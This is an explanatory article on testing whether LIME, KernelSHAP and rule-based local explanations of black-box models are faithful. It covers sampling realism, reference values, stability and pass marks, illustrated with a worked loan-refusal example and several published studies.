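# How to judge whether a local explanation of a black-box model can be trusted

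## How a local surrogate explanation is made

A local surrogate explanation uses a much simpler model to explain one output of a machine-learning model. Lenders, hospitals and courts rely on models that are too complicated for anyone to read, or that their owners keep closed. Anyone who can send such a model inputs and see its outputs can still study it. They can alter one input in many ways, record the model's output each time, and fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The complicated model is called the black box, written f. The input whose output is being explained is the instance, x, and the simple model is the surrogate, g.

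A local surrogate explanation depends on f being regular enough close to x for a simple model to copy, even if f is far too irregular to copy over all possible inputs. If f is too irregular close to x as well, g describes behavior that f does not have.

Take an applicant whom Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, use as an example: 22 years old, no job, no car, asking to borrow 10,000. The lender's model refuses. Suppose that the model returns a refusal score between 0 and 1, that the lender turns down anyone at 0.5 or above, and that this applicant scores 0.90 (the scores here and below are invented, to keep the arithmetic visible). A loan officer who runs an explanation tool might see this:

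- no job: +0.33
- amount over 5,000: +0.28
- age 25 or under: +0.18

The explanation on the officer's screen is a list of coefficients from a small regression, though it looks like a list of reasons. Every number in it depends on choices that the screen doesn't show.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known procedure of this kind, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). LIME first restates the instance in yes-or-no terms that a person can understand. For text, these terms record which words are present, and for an image, which patches of similar neighbouring pixels are present. For a row of a table, the standard software sorts the values of each numerical feature into bins, so that "age 22" becomes "age 25 or under". *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes the software's next steps for tabular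 data, which are less direct than the original paper suggests.

LIME generates samples by picking bins at random and drawing a number for each from a bell curve fitted to the data in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges. If binning is switched off, it instead adds random noise to x, scaled to each feature's spread in the training data. It deletes random words from text and greys out random patches of images. This procedure does not ensure that a sample resembles a person, sentence or picture that could exist.

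The black box computes f(z) for each sample z, which is the slowest step. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

Samples close to the instance should count for more, so LIME gives each one a weight:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

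D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A sample at distance σ gets a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets about 0.02, so the width determines which samples count as near. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) gives the default width for tabular data as three quarters of the square root of the number of features. The samples and their weights form the neighbourhood.

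LIME then looks for the linear g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum is a weighted squared error that measures how far g's outputs lie from those of f, with nearby samples counting most. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In the original paper, it limits g to K features by being zero up to K and infinite beyond that. Solving this exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the solution. They choose K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit those K by weighted least squares. The software that Amparore and colleagues describe differs slightly, fitting ridge regressions and adding features one at a time. In both versions, the explanation consists of the K fitted coefficients.

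We can now work out the loan officer's three numbers. If we hold the missing car fixed and allow one substitute for each of the other three features (age 40, a job as a clerk and a loan of 4,000), there are eight possible applicants. The kernel width here is about 0.85, so each replaced feature cuts a sample's weight to a quarter of what it was.

| Features left as they were | f(z) | Weight in LIME | Weight in KernelSHAP |
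|---|---|---|---|
| age, job, amount (the applicant) | 0.90 | 1 | exact match required |
| job, amount | 0.70 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| age, job | 0.60 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| age, amount | 0.55 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| job | 0.45 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| amount | 0.40 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| age | 0.30 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| none | 0.20 | 1/64 | exact match required |

Weighted least squares on these rows gives a constant of 0.104 and coefficients of 0.18 for age, 0.33 for job and 0.28 for amount. For the applicant, g returns 0.104 + 0.18 + 0.33 + 0.28 = 0.894 and f returns 0.90, so the gap at the instance is 0.006. The surrogate's error is much larger at the bottom row, where g returns 0.104 and f returns 0.20, but that row has so little weight that the error hardly affects the fit.

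### KernelSHAP

The last column of the table belongs to KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a different idea. They treat the prediction as a sum to divide among the features, and they divide it by a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value. Imagine revealing the applicant's features to the model one at a time. Each feature moves the prediction by some amount when it arrives, and the amount depends on what the model already has. The Shapley value of a feature is its average movement over all possible orders of arrival:

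φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, S runs over the sets of features that do not include i, and v(S) is the prediction when the features in S are present and the rest absent. In the table, the missing job raises the prediction by 0.25 if it is added first (0.45 − 0.20), by 0.30 if it is added second, whichever feature came before it, and by 0.35 if it is added last (0.90 − 0.55). Each position is equally likely, so the average is 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.15 for age and 0.25 for amount.

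Few models accept inputs with missing values, so KernelSHAP replaces absent features with values from a background set, which is usually either a single average row or a handful of typical ones. In the definition that Lundberg and Lee start from, the replacements depend on the features that are present (a plausible age for somebody with no job, say). In practice, KernelSHAP treats the features as independent and ignores the present features when it chooses replacements, so it too can give the black box combinations of values that could not occur.

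"Kernel" refers to a shortcut. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression on present-or-absent features returns exactly the Shapley values, provided that a sample with s of the M features present has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. The formula gives infinite weight when s is 0 or M. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, restate those two cases as hard constraints: the constant must equal the prediction with everything absent, and the constant plus all the attributions must equal f(x). Hence the property that people like about the method. In the example 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.70, which is 0.90 − 0.20 with nothing left over.

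The meaning of the 0.20 depends on the background. If the background is a fair sample of past applicants, the attributions sum to f(x) minus the average prediction. If it is a single average row, they sum to f(x) minus the prediction for an average applicant, which differs from the average prediction when f is nonlinear.

The Shapley kernel gives the most weight to samples that keep either nearly all or very few of the applicant's values. With ten features, a sample that keeps nine of those values has a weight of 0.1, as does a sample that keeps only one, while a sample that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. KernelSHAP is therefore "local" only in the sense that it explains one prediction, not because it favours samples near the applicant. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so thirty features have over a billion. By default, the official software evaluates 2M +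 2,048 subsets, where M is the number of features, or 2,108 for thirty features. Past about eleven features it therefore uses a random selection of subsets, and its results can vary between runs, as LIME's can.

### Rules instead of weights

Some methods give the loan officer a rule. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for a short set of conditions that is enough to keep the prediction the same whatever the values of the other features. For a model trained on data from a lending website, one such rule was that a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or less led to the prediction "bad loan". The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, sampling until it can establish with high confidence that f gives the same output on at least 95% of the generated samples that satisfy the rule. That percentage is the rule's precision, and its coverage is the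 share of all generated samples to which it applies. The method fits no surrogate g that could be compared with f. LORE, the method of Guidotti and colleagues, fits a decision tree as its surrogate. A genetic algorithm generates the samples, half of them close to the instance with the same decision and half close to it with the opposite one. The explanation consists of the tree's path to the instance and the nearest paths that lead to the opposite decision. For the 22-year-old, the rule is that an applicant aged 25 or under with no job who asks for more than 5,000 is refused. The explanation also says that the applicant would get a loan if they were over 25 and borrowed 5,000 or less, or if they had a job as a clerk and owned a car.

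### What each number means

LIME and KernelSHAP both attach a number to each feature, but the two numbers measure different things. People read them the same way because the tools draw both as bars.

For raw numeric features, a LIME coefficient is a slope that measures how fast the surrogate's output changes as the feature changes near x. Slopes depend on units, so ranking them requires features on a common scale. By default, LIME bins numeric features, and Sokol and colleagues point out that the coefficient is then the effect of being inside the applicant's bin rather than anywhere outside it. The +0.18 for "age 25 or under" therefore does not measure whether 23 is better than 22. For text, the coefficient is the effect of the word being present rather than deleted.

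A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the reference one. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula multiplies the slope by the feature's distance from its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). If the score rises by 0.03 for every extra thousand borrowed, an applicant who asks for 10,000 when the average is 4,000 gets an attribution of 0.18 for the amount. If the average were also 10,000, the attribution would be zero, even though the model would be just as sensitive to the amount.

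The reverse can also happen. If the model penalises everyone under 25 equally, small changes around age 22 don't affect its output, so the slope is zero, but the Shapley value measured from an average age of 40 can be large. Amparore and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation are "not directly comparable", which matters when someone cites agreement between LIME and SHAP as proof that both are right.

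Changing the reference values can change a Shapley value even when the model and the prediction stay the same. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, f multiplies two features, x₁ and x₂, and both equal 1. With the reference (0, 0), each feature gets half of the output. With (1, 0), the second gets all of it, because only that feature differs from the reference. Both results are correct, but for different comparisons. Shapley values also don't establish causes in the world. If having no job has an attribution of +0.30, finding one would not necessarily lower the score by 0.30, because somebody who finds a job usually changes in other ways that the model also uses.

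### True, right, persuasive

A loan officer looking at the bars may wonder whether f really depends on those features in that way or whether f is right about the applicant, or may simply feel convinced. The bars can be accurate about f, f can be right about the applicant, and the officer can be convinced, and any one of these can be true without the others more easily than one would expect.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also think faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler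 than the model loses something, so there will always be a counterexample, and it is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for this model around this input.

A faithful explanation is especially useful when the model it describes is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. The training data support this, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone who judged the explanation by how sensible its reasons looked would have rejected it and missed the evidence that the classifier had learned the wrong thing.

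People can be persuaded to trust a model even without an explanation of its reasons. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everybody else would pass. They showed its predictions to 83 people, with varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant material such as overall accuracy, histograms and profiles of similar candidates. People who saw all of this material agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. When the model was wrong, they followed it in 89.3% of cases, compared with 75.3%. The groups were small and the material was not LIME output, but seeing accurate details did not stop people from following wrong predictions.

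Jacovi and Goldberg think users should not be left to judge faithfulness for themselves, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, offer some experimental support. They showed 200 people charts with highlights that overlapped the truly decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and asked them to predict a simulated classifier's decisions. People did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100% (the result for 85% was inconclusive). Their own ratings tracked how well they had done only when the explanations were fully correct, so user surveys are a poor way to find bad explanations.

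### Where the checks apply

Testing for faithfulness therefore means checking the explanation against f and examining the steps that produced the numbers. A fault in one step can show up in another. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) note in *Which LIME should I trust?* that a surrogate may copy the black box badly because it is too simple or because the sampling gave it no useful points to learn from. The table lists each check beside the step it examines.

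| Step | What somebody has to choose | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Generating samples, or filling absent features with reference values | Which artificial inputs f receives | Realism of the samples |
| Weighting the samples | How close a sample must be to count | Locality |
| Fitting g to the outputs of f | What form g takes | Faithfulness, by comparing g with f and by changing the named features and querying f again |
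| Drawing samples at random | How many samples, and which random seed | Stability |
| Cutting the list to K features, or a rule to a few conditions | How much to leave out | Compactness |
| Picking LIME, KernelSHAP or a rule method to begin with | Which kind of number or rule to report | Agreement with a second method |

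## What to fix before any test is run

Two people can explain the same loan refusal with the same software, get different bar charts, and both be right. They may have explained different outputs, such as the refusal score and the yes-or-no decision, or compared the applicant with different people, such as an average customer and someone who only just got a loan. If neither wrote down these choices, nobody can tell whether the difference is a fault. A tester should therefore choose the output and the comparison, and write both down, before looking at any result.

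### The output

LIME and KernelSHAP explain one output at a time, and a classifier usually produces several, so the tester first has to choose which class to explain. With two classes, the choice affects only the signs, because a feature that adds 0.30 to the refusal score takes 0.30 off the approval score. With more classes, the features that favour "invoice" are not necessarily the ones that count against "form", so the record has to name the class.

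The scale matters too. Many classifiers compute a score with no upper or lower limit and then squeeze it into a probability p between 0 and 1. The unlimited score is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and a tool may explain either one. It may also explain the bare decision, 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan. These are the Shapley values of all three for the 22-year-old applicant, treating the lender's score as a probability:

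| Output explained | Prediction minus reference | No job | Amount | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Log-odds | 3.58 | 1.48 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Decision | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Every row is correct, but in the last one the missing job is no longer the main reason. The model refuses the loan as long as any two of the three features stay as they are and grants it if only one does, so the three are interchangeable for the decision. The log-odds keep the same order here, but they stretch differences near 0 and 1. Going from 0.90 to 0.97 adds 1.28, while going from 0.40 to 0.50 adds only 0.41. A feature that matters mostly at the extremes can therefore rank higher on log-odds than on probability.

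### The units

An explanation can refer only to the units it is given. In a table these are usually the columns, but software often turns an occupation column into several yes-or-no columns, one for each job (one-hot encoding). Suppose a tool treats those columns as separate features and splits the 0.30 for having no job evenly between "no job" and "clerk". Each gets 0.15, so the amount, at 0.25, now ranks first. The tester can avoid this by switching all the occupation columns together. Binning a number also changes the unit, because the explanation can then refer only to the bin.

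Images have no columns, so someone has to decide where each feature begins and ends. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much that decision matters for LIME. They trained a standard image network on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They varied only how they divided the page into regions. Two of their methods, Quickshift and SLIC, group neighbouring pixels that look alike and were designed for photographs. The others used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, a plain grid, or both. LIME hid regions by blacking them out.

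| Regions | Agreement between runs | Local fit (R²) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

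Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means every run ranks the regions in the same order. R² is the share of the variation in the network's scores that the surrogate reproduces. Insertion summarises how fast the score rises as regions are restored to a blacked-out page, most important first, so higher is better. Deletion summarises the score as regions are blacked out in the same order, so lower is better.

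Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results to regions that match the structure of a document. Judging by their own figures, I think this is only part of the explanation. The plain 4 × 4 grid ignores that structure yet has the steadiest ranks of all, while text boxes combined with a fine grid do worse than SLIC.

Much of the stability seems to come from having fewer regions, since LIME then has fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of samples. Making the rest of the page into a single extra region cuts the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179, probably because that part of the page now starts out black, in which case the two scores come from different tests.

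The choice of regions also affected whether a reader could spot a flaw in the network. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes that reveal their category, and earlier researchers had found that models rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages, and LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them when it used text boxes. With SLIC regions, the code was in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. The comparison favours text boxes, because it uses only pages where they put the code first, and it covers a single network. But some gap is expected, because SLIC tends to merge a small code with the background around it, and LIME then has no separate coefficient for the code.

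### Reference values, samples and seeds

A Shapley value depends on what the applicant is compared with, so the record should identify the rows that supply the reference values. For an image, it should include the colour used to hide a region. For text, it should specify whether the tool deletes a word or replaces it.

The tester should next fix the sampling rule. For LIME, this means how the tool alters the features, how it measures distance, and the kernel width. For KernelSHAP, it means how the tool picks subsets of features. The tester should also record the software version, because defaults change, and K, the number of features in the explanation. In LIME, K affects the fit as well as the display.

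The number of samples needed depends partly on the units. In the document study, pages with few regions reached steady rankings with fewer samples than pages with many. The number of queries can also be a problem, since 20 runs of 5,000 samples need 100,000 queries, which the owner of a closed model may not allow. Recording the random seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't show that another seed would give the same answer. It is better to fix a list of seeds, say 1 to 20, and report every run, so that nobody can pick the one whose explanation looks most sensible.

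### A checklist for the record

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that anyone reporting an attribution should state. They group them by the question asked, the method used and the evidence for the result, and fill them in for an illustrative credit-risk model:

| Group | What to state | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The model, its training, the number explained and the input | Boosted decision trees; probability of default for one record |
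| Question | What counts as a feature, and any change made for display | The 14 columns of the dataset |
| Question | The reference values | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| Method | What replaces an absent feature, or how the tool alters samples | Reference values, whatever the other features are |
| Method | Which combinations of features enter the calculation | All of them, through an exact method for trees |
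| Method | Which mathematical guarantees hold | Seven, including that the attributions add up |
| Method | Approximation error, sample budget and seeds | No sampling error |
| Evidence | Whether the explanation changes when somebody randomises the model or its data | It does: similarity below 0.1 |
| Evidence | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | A faithfulness error of 0.012 under small random changes |
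| Evidence | Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio correlate at 0.71 |

The example meets the checklist except that it gives no figure for stability. An exact calculation has no run-to-run noise, but two nearly identical applicants could still get different explanations. An outsider who can only send inputs to the model also cannot randomise it. The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and it is meant for attributions. An explanation given as a rule needs an entry for the precision the tester demanded and the samples to which that precision refers.

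The first two items are the most useful when explanations conflict. Sarpong and Commey advise anyone comparing two methods to check the output and the units first. The ten items don't include the explanation's purpose or the score it has to reach.

### What the explanation is for

A loan officer who wants a shortlist needs the ranks to be stable only around the cutoff. LIME ranked the missing job first, the amount second and age third. A shortlist of two stays the same as long as age remains third, even if the other two swap places.

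An officer who wants to write that the missing job added "about 0.3" needs the size of the effect, as well as its rank, to be similar across runs. Two runs could both rank the missing job first but give it values of 0.15 and 0.45, so perfect agreement on ranks would not justify the figure.

The only way to know whether changing a feature would reverse a decision is to make the change and query the model again. The job is first on the list, so the officer might tell the applicant to find one. But replacing "no job" with "clerk" only lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.55, and the lender refuses at 0.5 or above. LIME's surrogate predicts 0.56, so the advice fails even though the explanation is accurate. If the applicant worked as a clerk and asked for 4,000, the score would fall to 0.30. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers have nevertheless interpreted attributions in published papers as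 the effect of changing a feature.

The reasons that a lender must give a refused applicant most closely resemble a shortlist. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to state their principal reasons. According to the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, these must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender may select the reasons by comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, so either group can supply the reference values. The changes to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026, listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, concern other matters. The bureau withdrew its circular on refusals by complex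 algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty in the regulation remains. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope notes. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify such systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether an applicant can use Article 86 before then. A private lender's system already in use by that date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to the text of Article 111 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments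 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Pass marks

A pass mark is the score at which the tester will accept an explanation on a given check. The tester should set it before seeing results, because any of the settings above could be changed and the test rerun until the explanation passes. Suppose a poor explanation has a one-in-five chance of passing at any one setting. Somebody who tries ten independent settings and keeps the best result has an 89% chance of a pass (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real settings are not independent, so the chance would usually be lower, but still well above one in five. A tester who needs to experiment can do so on other applicants, then fix the settings before testing the explanation for the applicant in question.

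No single threshold, such as an R² of at least 0.5, works everywhere. In the document study, explanations of the same network would on average pass that threshold when built on text boxes (0.557) and fail it when built on SLIC (0.218). The regions with the highest R², 0.571, also had the worst deletion score, so a good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. The right threshold also depends on the scale of the output. For the loan applicant, LIME's gap at the instance is 0.006 as a probability but 0.065 in log-odds, so a limit of 0.01 would accept the same gap on the first scale and reject it on the second.

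The pass mark has to depend on how the explanation will be used. For a list of two features, the tester might require the same two on top in at least 19 of 20 runs. For a statement of size, all 20 values might have to lie within 0.05 of their average. For advice, the changed application has to score below 0.5 when the tester submits it. The 0.5 comes from the lender's rule, while the 19 and the 0.05 are judgements about how much error the applicant and the lender can bear. A tester checking an explanation of a film recommendation could reasonably accept more error.

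## Are the generated samples realistic?

LIME and KernelSHAP query the black box with generated inputs, some of which could not exist. Suppose the substitute values for the 22-year-old applicant come from a 67-year-old retiree instead of a 40-year-old clerk, and the lender's model f returns the same eight scores as before. Whenever KernelSHAP keeps the applicant's age and replaces the occupation, the input to f describes a 22-year-old retiree.

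Only two of the eight inputs describe a young pensioner: the one with the applicant's age and amount (0.55) and the one with just the applicant's age (0.30). But the attribution for having no job is a weighted average of four score differences, and half the weight is on differences that involve a young pensioner. If f returned 0.85 instead of 0.55 for the young pensioner who wants 10,000, the attribution for no job would fall from 0.30 to 0.20, and the one for the amount would rise from 0.25 to 0.30. The amount would become the main reason for the refusal, although f would still give every possible applicant the same score as before.

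Outputs like that 0.85 are extrapolations. Training fits f to real records and does little to control its outputs elsewhere, so two models that are equally accurate on real applicants can disagree widely about 22-year-old pensioners. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) make this objection in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. Permutation here means shuffling one feature's values among the records regardless of the other features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, find extrapolation errors in all non-trivial measures of variable importance and propose versions that restrict the shuffling. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that a model can also behave differently on unrealistic samples than on real inputs, which can make the explanation misleading.

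A sample can be possible but still unrealistic. For example, two features might each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Among real records, the difference between them then has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. If a program draws the two features independently, the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. About half of the generated samples then have a difference of more than 0.95, which is three times the standard deviation among real records, compared with 0.3% of real records. Each feature's values are still ordinary, so inspecting the columns one at a time won't reveal the problem.

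KernelSHAP breaks fewer of these links between features than LIME does when its background consists of real rows. It combines part of the applicant's record with part of another person's, so the replacement values are at least consistent with one another, whereas LIME's usual sampling for tables draws every feature separately. According to *Regional Explanations* (2026), there is no guarantee that f behaves on such samples as it does on observed data.

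### Counting and comparing the samples

Unrealistic samples matter in proportion to their weight, so a tester should report the weighted share

Σ π(z) · b(z) / Σ π(z)

where b(z) is 1 for an unrealistic sample and 0 for any other. Suppose that LIME adds independent noise to an applicant who is average on both of the correlated features, with a kernel width of 1.06 (the default for two features). Half of the samples still lie more than three real standard deviations out, but they carry only about 26% of the weight, because the most extreme ones are also far from the applicant. The weights can change the comparison between methods too. The two young pensioners have 16% of the total weight in LIME, but they make up a third of the weighted inputs in KernelSHAP.

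The easiest test is to count breaches of domain rules. The tester writes down combinations that cannot occur, such as a 22-year-old pensioner, more years in work than years since leaving school, or two occupations marked "yes" where the form allows one, and a short program checks every sample. Running the program on some real records first is worthwhile, because a rule that real applicants break is a bad rule. This test needs no access to the lender's data, and any breach it finds is definite. Finding none proves little, though, because the correlated features above break no rule that anyone would think to write down.

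To catch that kind of fault, the tester can measure how far each sample lies from the nearest real record. The distance should take correlation into account. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use one that serves well here:

D(z, r) = √[ (z − r)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − r) / M ]

Here r is a real record, M is the number of features and Σ is the covariance matrix of the real data. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from (0, 0). If the two features have a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives a distance of 0.72 for the first point and 4.47 for the second, because real records hardly ever have one feature high and the other low.

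To interpret a distance of 4.47, the tester needs to know how far apart real records usually are. The tester sets aside some real records, measures how far each lies from its nearest neighbour among the rest, and finds the distance that 95% of them stay within. About 5% of real records therefore exceed this limit. If generated samples that carry 40% of the total weight exceed it, they are much more unusual than real applicants usually are. The result can mislead when data are sparse, because an unusual but genuine applicant has no close neighbours. It can also mislead when there are many features, because all distances become fairly similar.

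Another approach is to train a second classifier to separate generated samples from real records, then test it on unseen samples and records. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random generated sample as more artificial than a random real record. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart. For the two correlated features, ranking samples and records by the size of the difference between the features gives an AUC of 0.86.

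The result depends on the choice of classifier. A plain logistic regression on those same two features would score about 0.5, since both groups have the same averages and only the relation between the features differs. A small forest of decision trees would detect that difference. A classifier can just as easily score high by using differences that don't affect f's output. For example, LIME can generate an age of 34.71, and a classifier that detects the decimals will score close to 1 even if f treats 34.71 and 35 alike. The tester should round such values before training the classifier.

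A two-sample test checks whether two sets of records could have come from the same distribution. A common one uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It searches a large family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the two sets, and rejects a shared distribution if that difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce. With thousands of samples, it will reject over differences too small to matter, so a rejection should be accompanied by the AUC or the weighted share to show how large the difference is.

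The real records used in the last three tests must also be local. By design, LIME gives more weight to samples near the applicant, so a comparison with the lender's entire customer base would mistake that concentration for a lack of realism. The tester can avoid this by giving real records the same distance weights as the samples. An outsider with no customer records may have to use a public loan dataset, in which case some of the difference will arise because the people in it differ from the lender's customers.

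### LIME's samples against real text

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, examined LIME's samples on the task Ribeiro and colleagues first used to demonstrate LIME, which was telling messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. For each of 717 test messages, they took n of LIME's samples, which are copies of the message with random words removed, and the n most similar training messages. They used an MMD test to check whether the two sets came from the same distribution, and then whether the black box's scores for the two sets did. If there were no real difference, about 5% of tests should still reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

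| n | Rejections, comparing the texts | Rejections, comparing f's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 417 (58%) | 239 (33%) |
| 10 | 710 (99%) | 336 (47%) |
| 20 | 717 (100%) | 515 (72%) |
| 100 | 717 (100%) | 716 (99.9%) |

They also compared photographs altered by LIME with random photographs from the class the network predicted. All 188 tests rejected the hypothesis that the two sets came from the same distribution, at every sample size from 50 up.

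These figures would probably look about as bad even if LIME's samples were perfect. A hundred fluent variations on one message would still differ as a group from a hundred messages by different people, and the test can't distinguish that difference from broken grammar. It also appears to count all samples equally, whereas LIME gives less weight to copies with more words missing.

Rahnama and Boström report that the divergence increases with the number of samples, n. For the photographs, it is about 0.131 times n at every size they tried (6.56 at 50 and 65.32 at 500), which suggests that the statistic simply scales with n. A shift in f's scores isn't necessarily a fault either, since LIME removes words to see how the score changes. The study does show that LIME's samples are not interchangeable with nearby real texts. It doesn't establish how much this harms the explanation, though in some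 cases a larger shift went with a surrogate that copied f less well.

### Deleting the impossible samples

Removing the unrealistic samples and fitting the surrogate again shows directly whether they matter. If f returned 0.85 for the young pensioner who wants 10,000, LIME's coefficients would change from 0.33 to 0.14 for no job, from 0.28 to 0.33 for the amount and from 0.18 to 0.23 for age. Without the two young pensioners, the coefficients are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.19, and they no longer depend on f's scores for people who can't exist.

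After the repair, all the remaining inputs with a changed occupation are 67 years old, so the new 0.29 measures how having no job affects the score of a 67-year-old. The surrogate applies it to a 22-year-old because it treats the effect as the same at every age. A better repair would be to draw the substitute values from somebody who could be the applicant's age, such as a 24-year-old clerk. KernelSHAP needs this second repair in any case, because its exact calculation uses every combination of features and can't skip two of them.

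Restricting the samples to realistic ones also makes it harder to separate the effects of correlated features. When two features have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient in an ordinary regression is about 3.2 times what it would be with independent features and the same number of samples. Rahnama and Boström suggest sampling from real records near the instance, which would avoid impossible inputs but would still make correlated features hard to separate.

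### Language models and inpainting

Deleting words from a text can produce unnatural samples, such as "movie bad" from "The movie was bad". A language model can replace the words instead. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) randomly chooses which words of a sentence to keep, then uses a language model to fill the gaps so that the result reads naturally. Each explanation uses 20 such sentences. The language model is instructed to preserve the black box's predicted label in half of them and to push the prediction towards a different label in the other half.

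The method was tested on 150 short texts, 50 from each of three collections. Each explanation's score measures how well its ranking of words matches the words human annotators had marked as important. The score is again an AUC, so a random ranking gets 0.5. LLiMe is an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase freely, and Integrated Gradients is a method that needs access to the model's internals.

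| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues describe the 34% to 135% improvement over LIME as a gain in fidelity, but agreement with human annotators measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, not faithfulness. The word importances may also partly reflect the language model rather than the model being explained, since the method tends to mask words such as strong sentiment terms to change the label.

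LIME's score of 0.255 is also odd because it is far worse than random. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. This could have happened if the signs of LIME's coefficients referred to the opposite class. Whatever the cause, the 135% improvement is weak evidence that better sentences produced a better explanation.

Generating the sentences with Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 23 seconds and 2,650 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per explanation. For the same 150 texts, LIME-LLM needed 150 calls to a language model, while LLiMe needed 3,550 and took 11 hours. LLiMe also failed on 86% of the toxic texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. Testers explaining a content-moderation model may well have the same problem.

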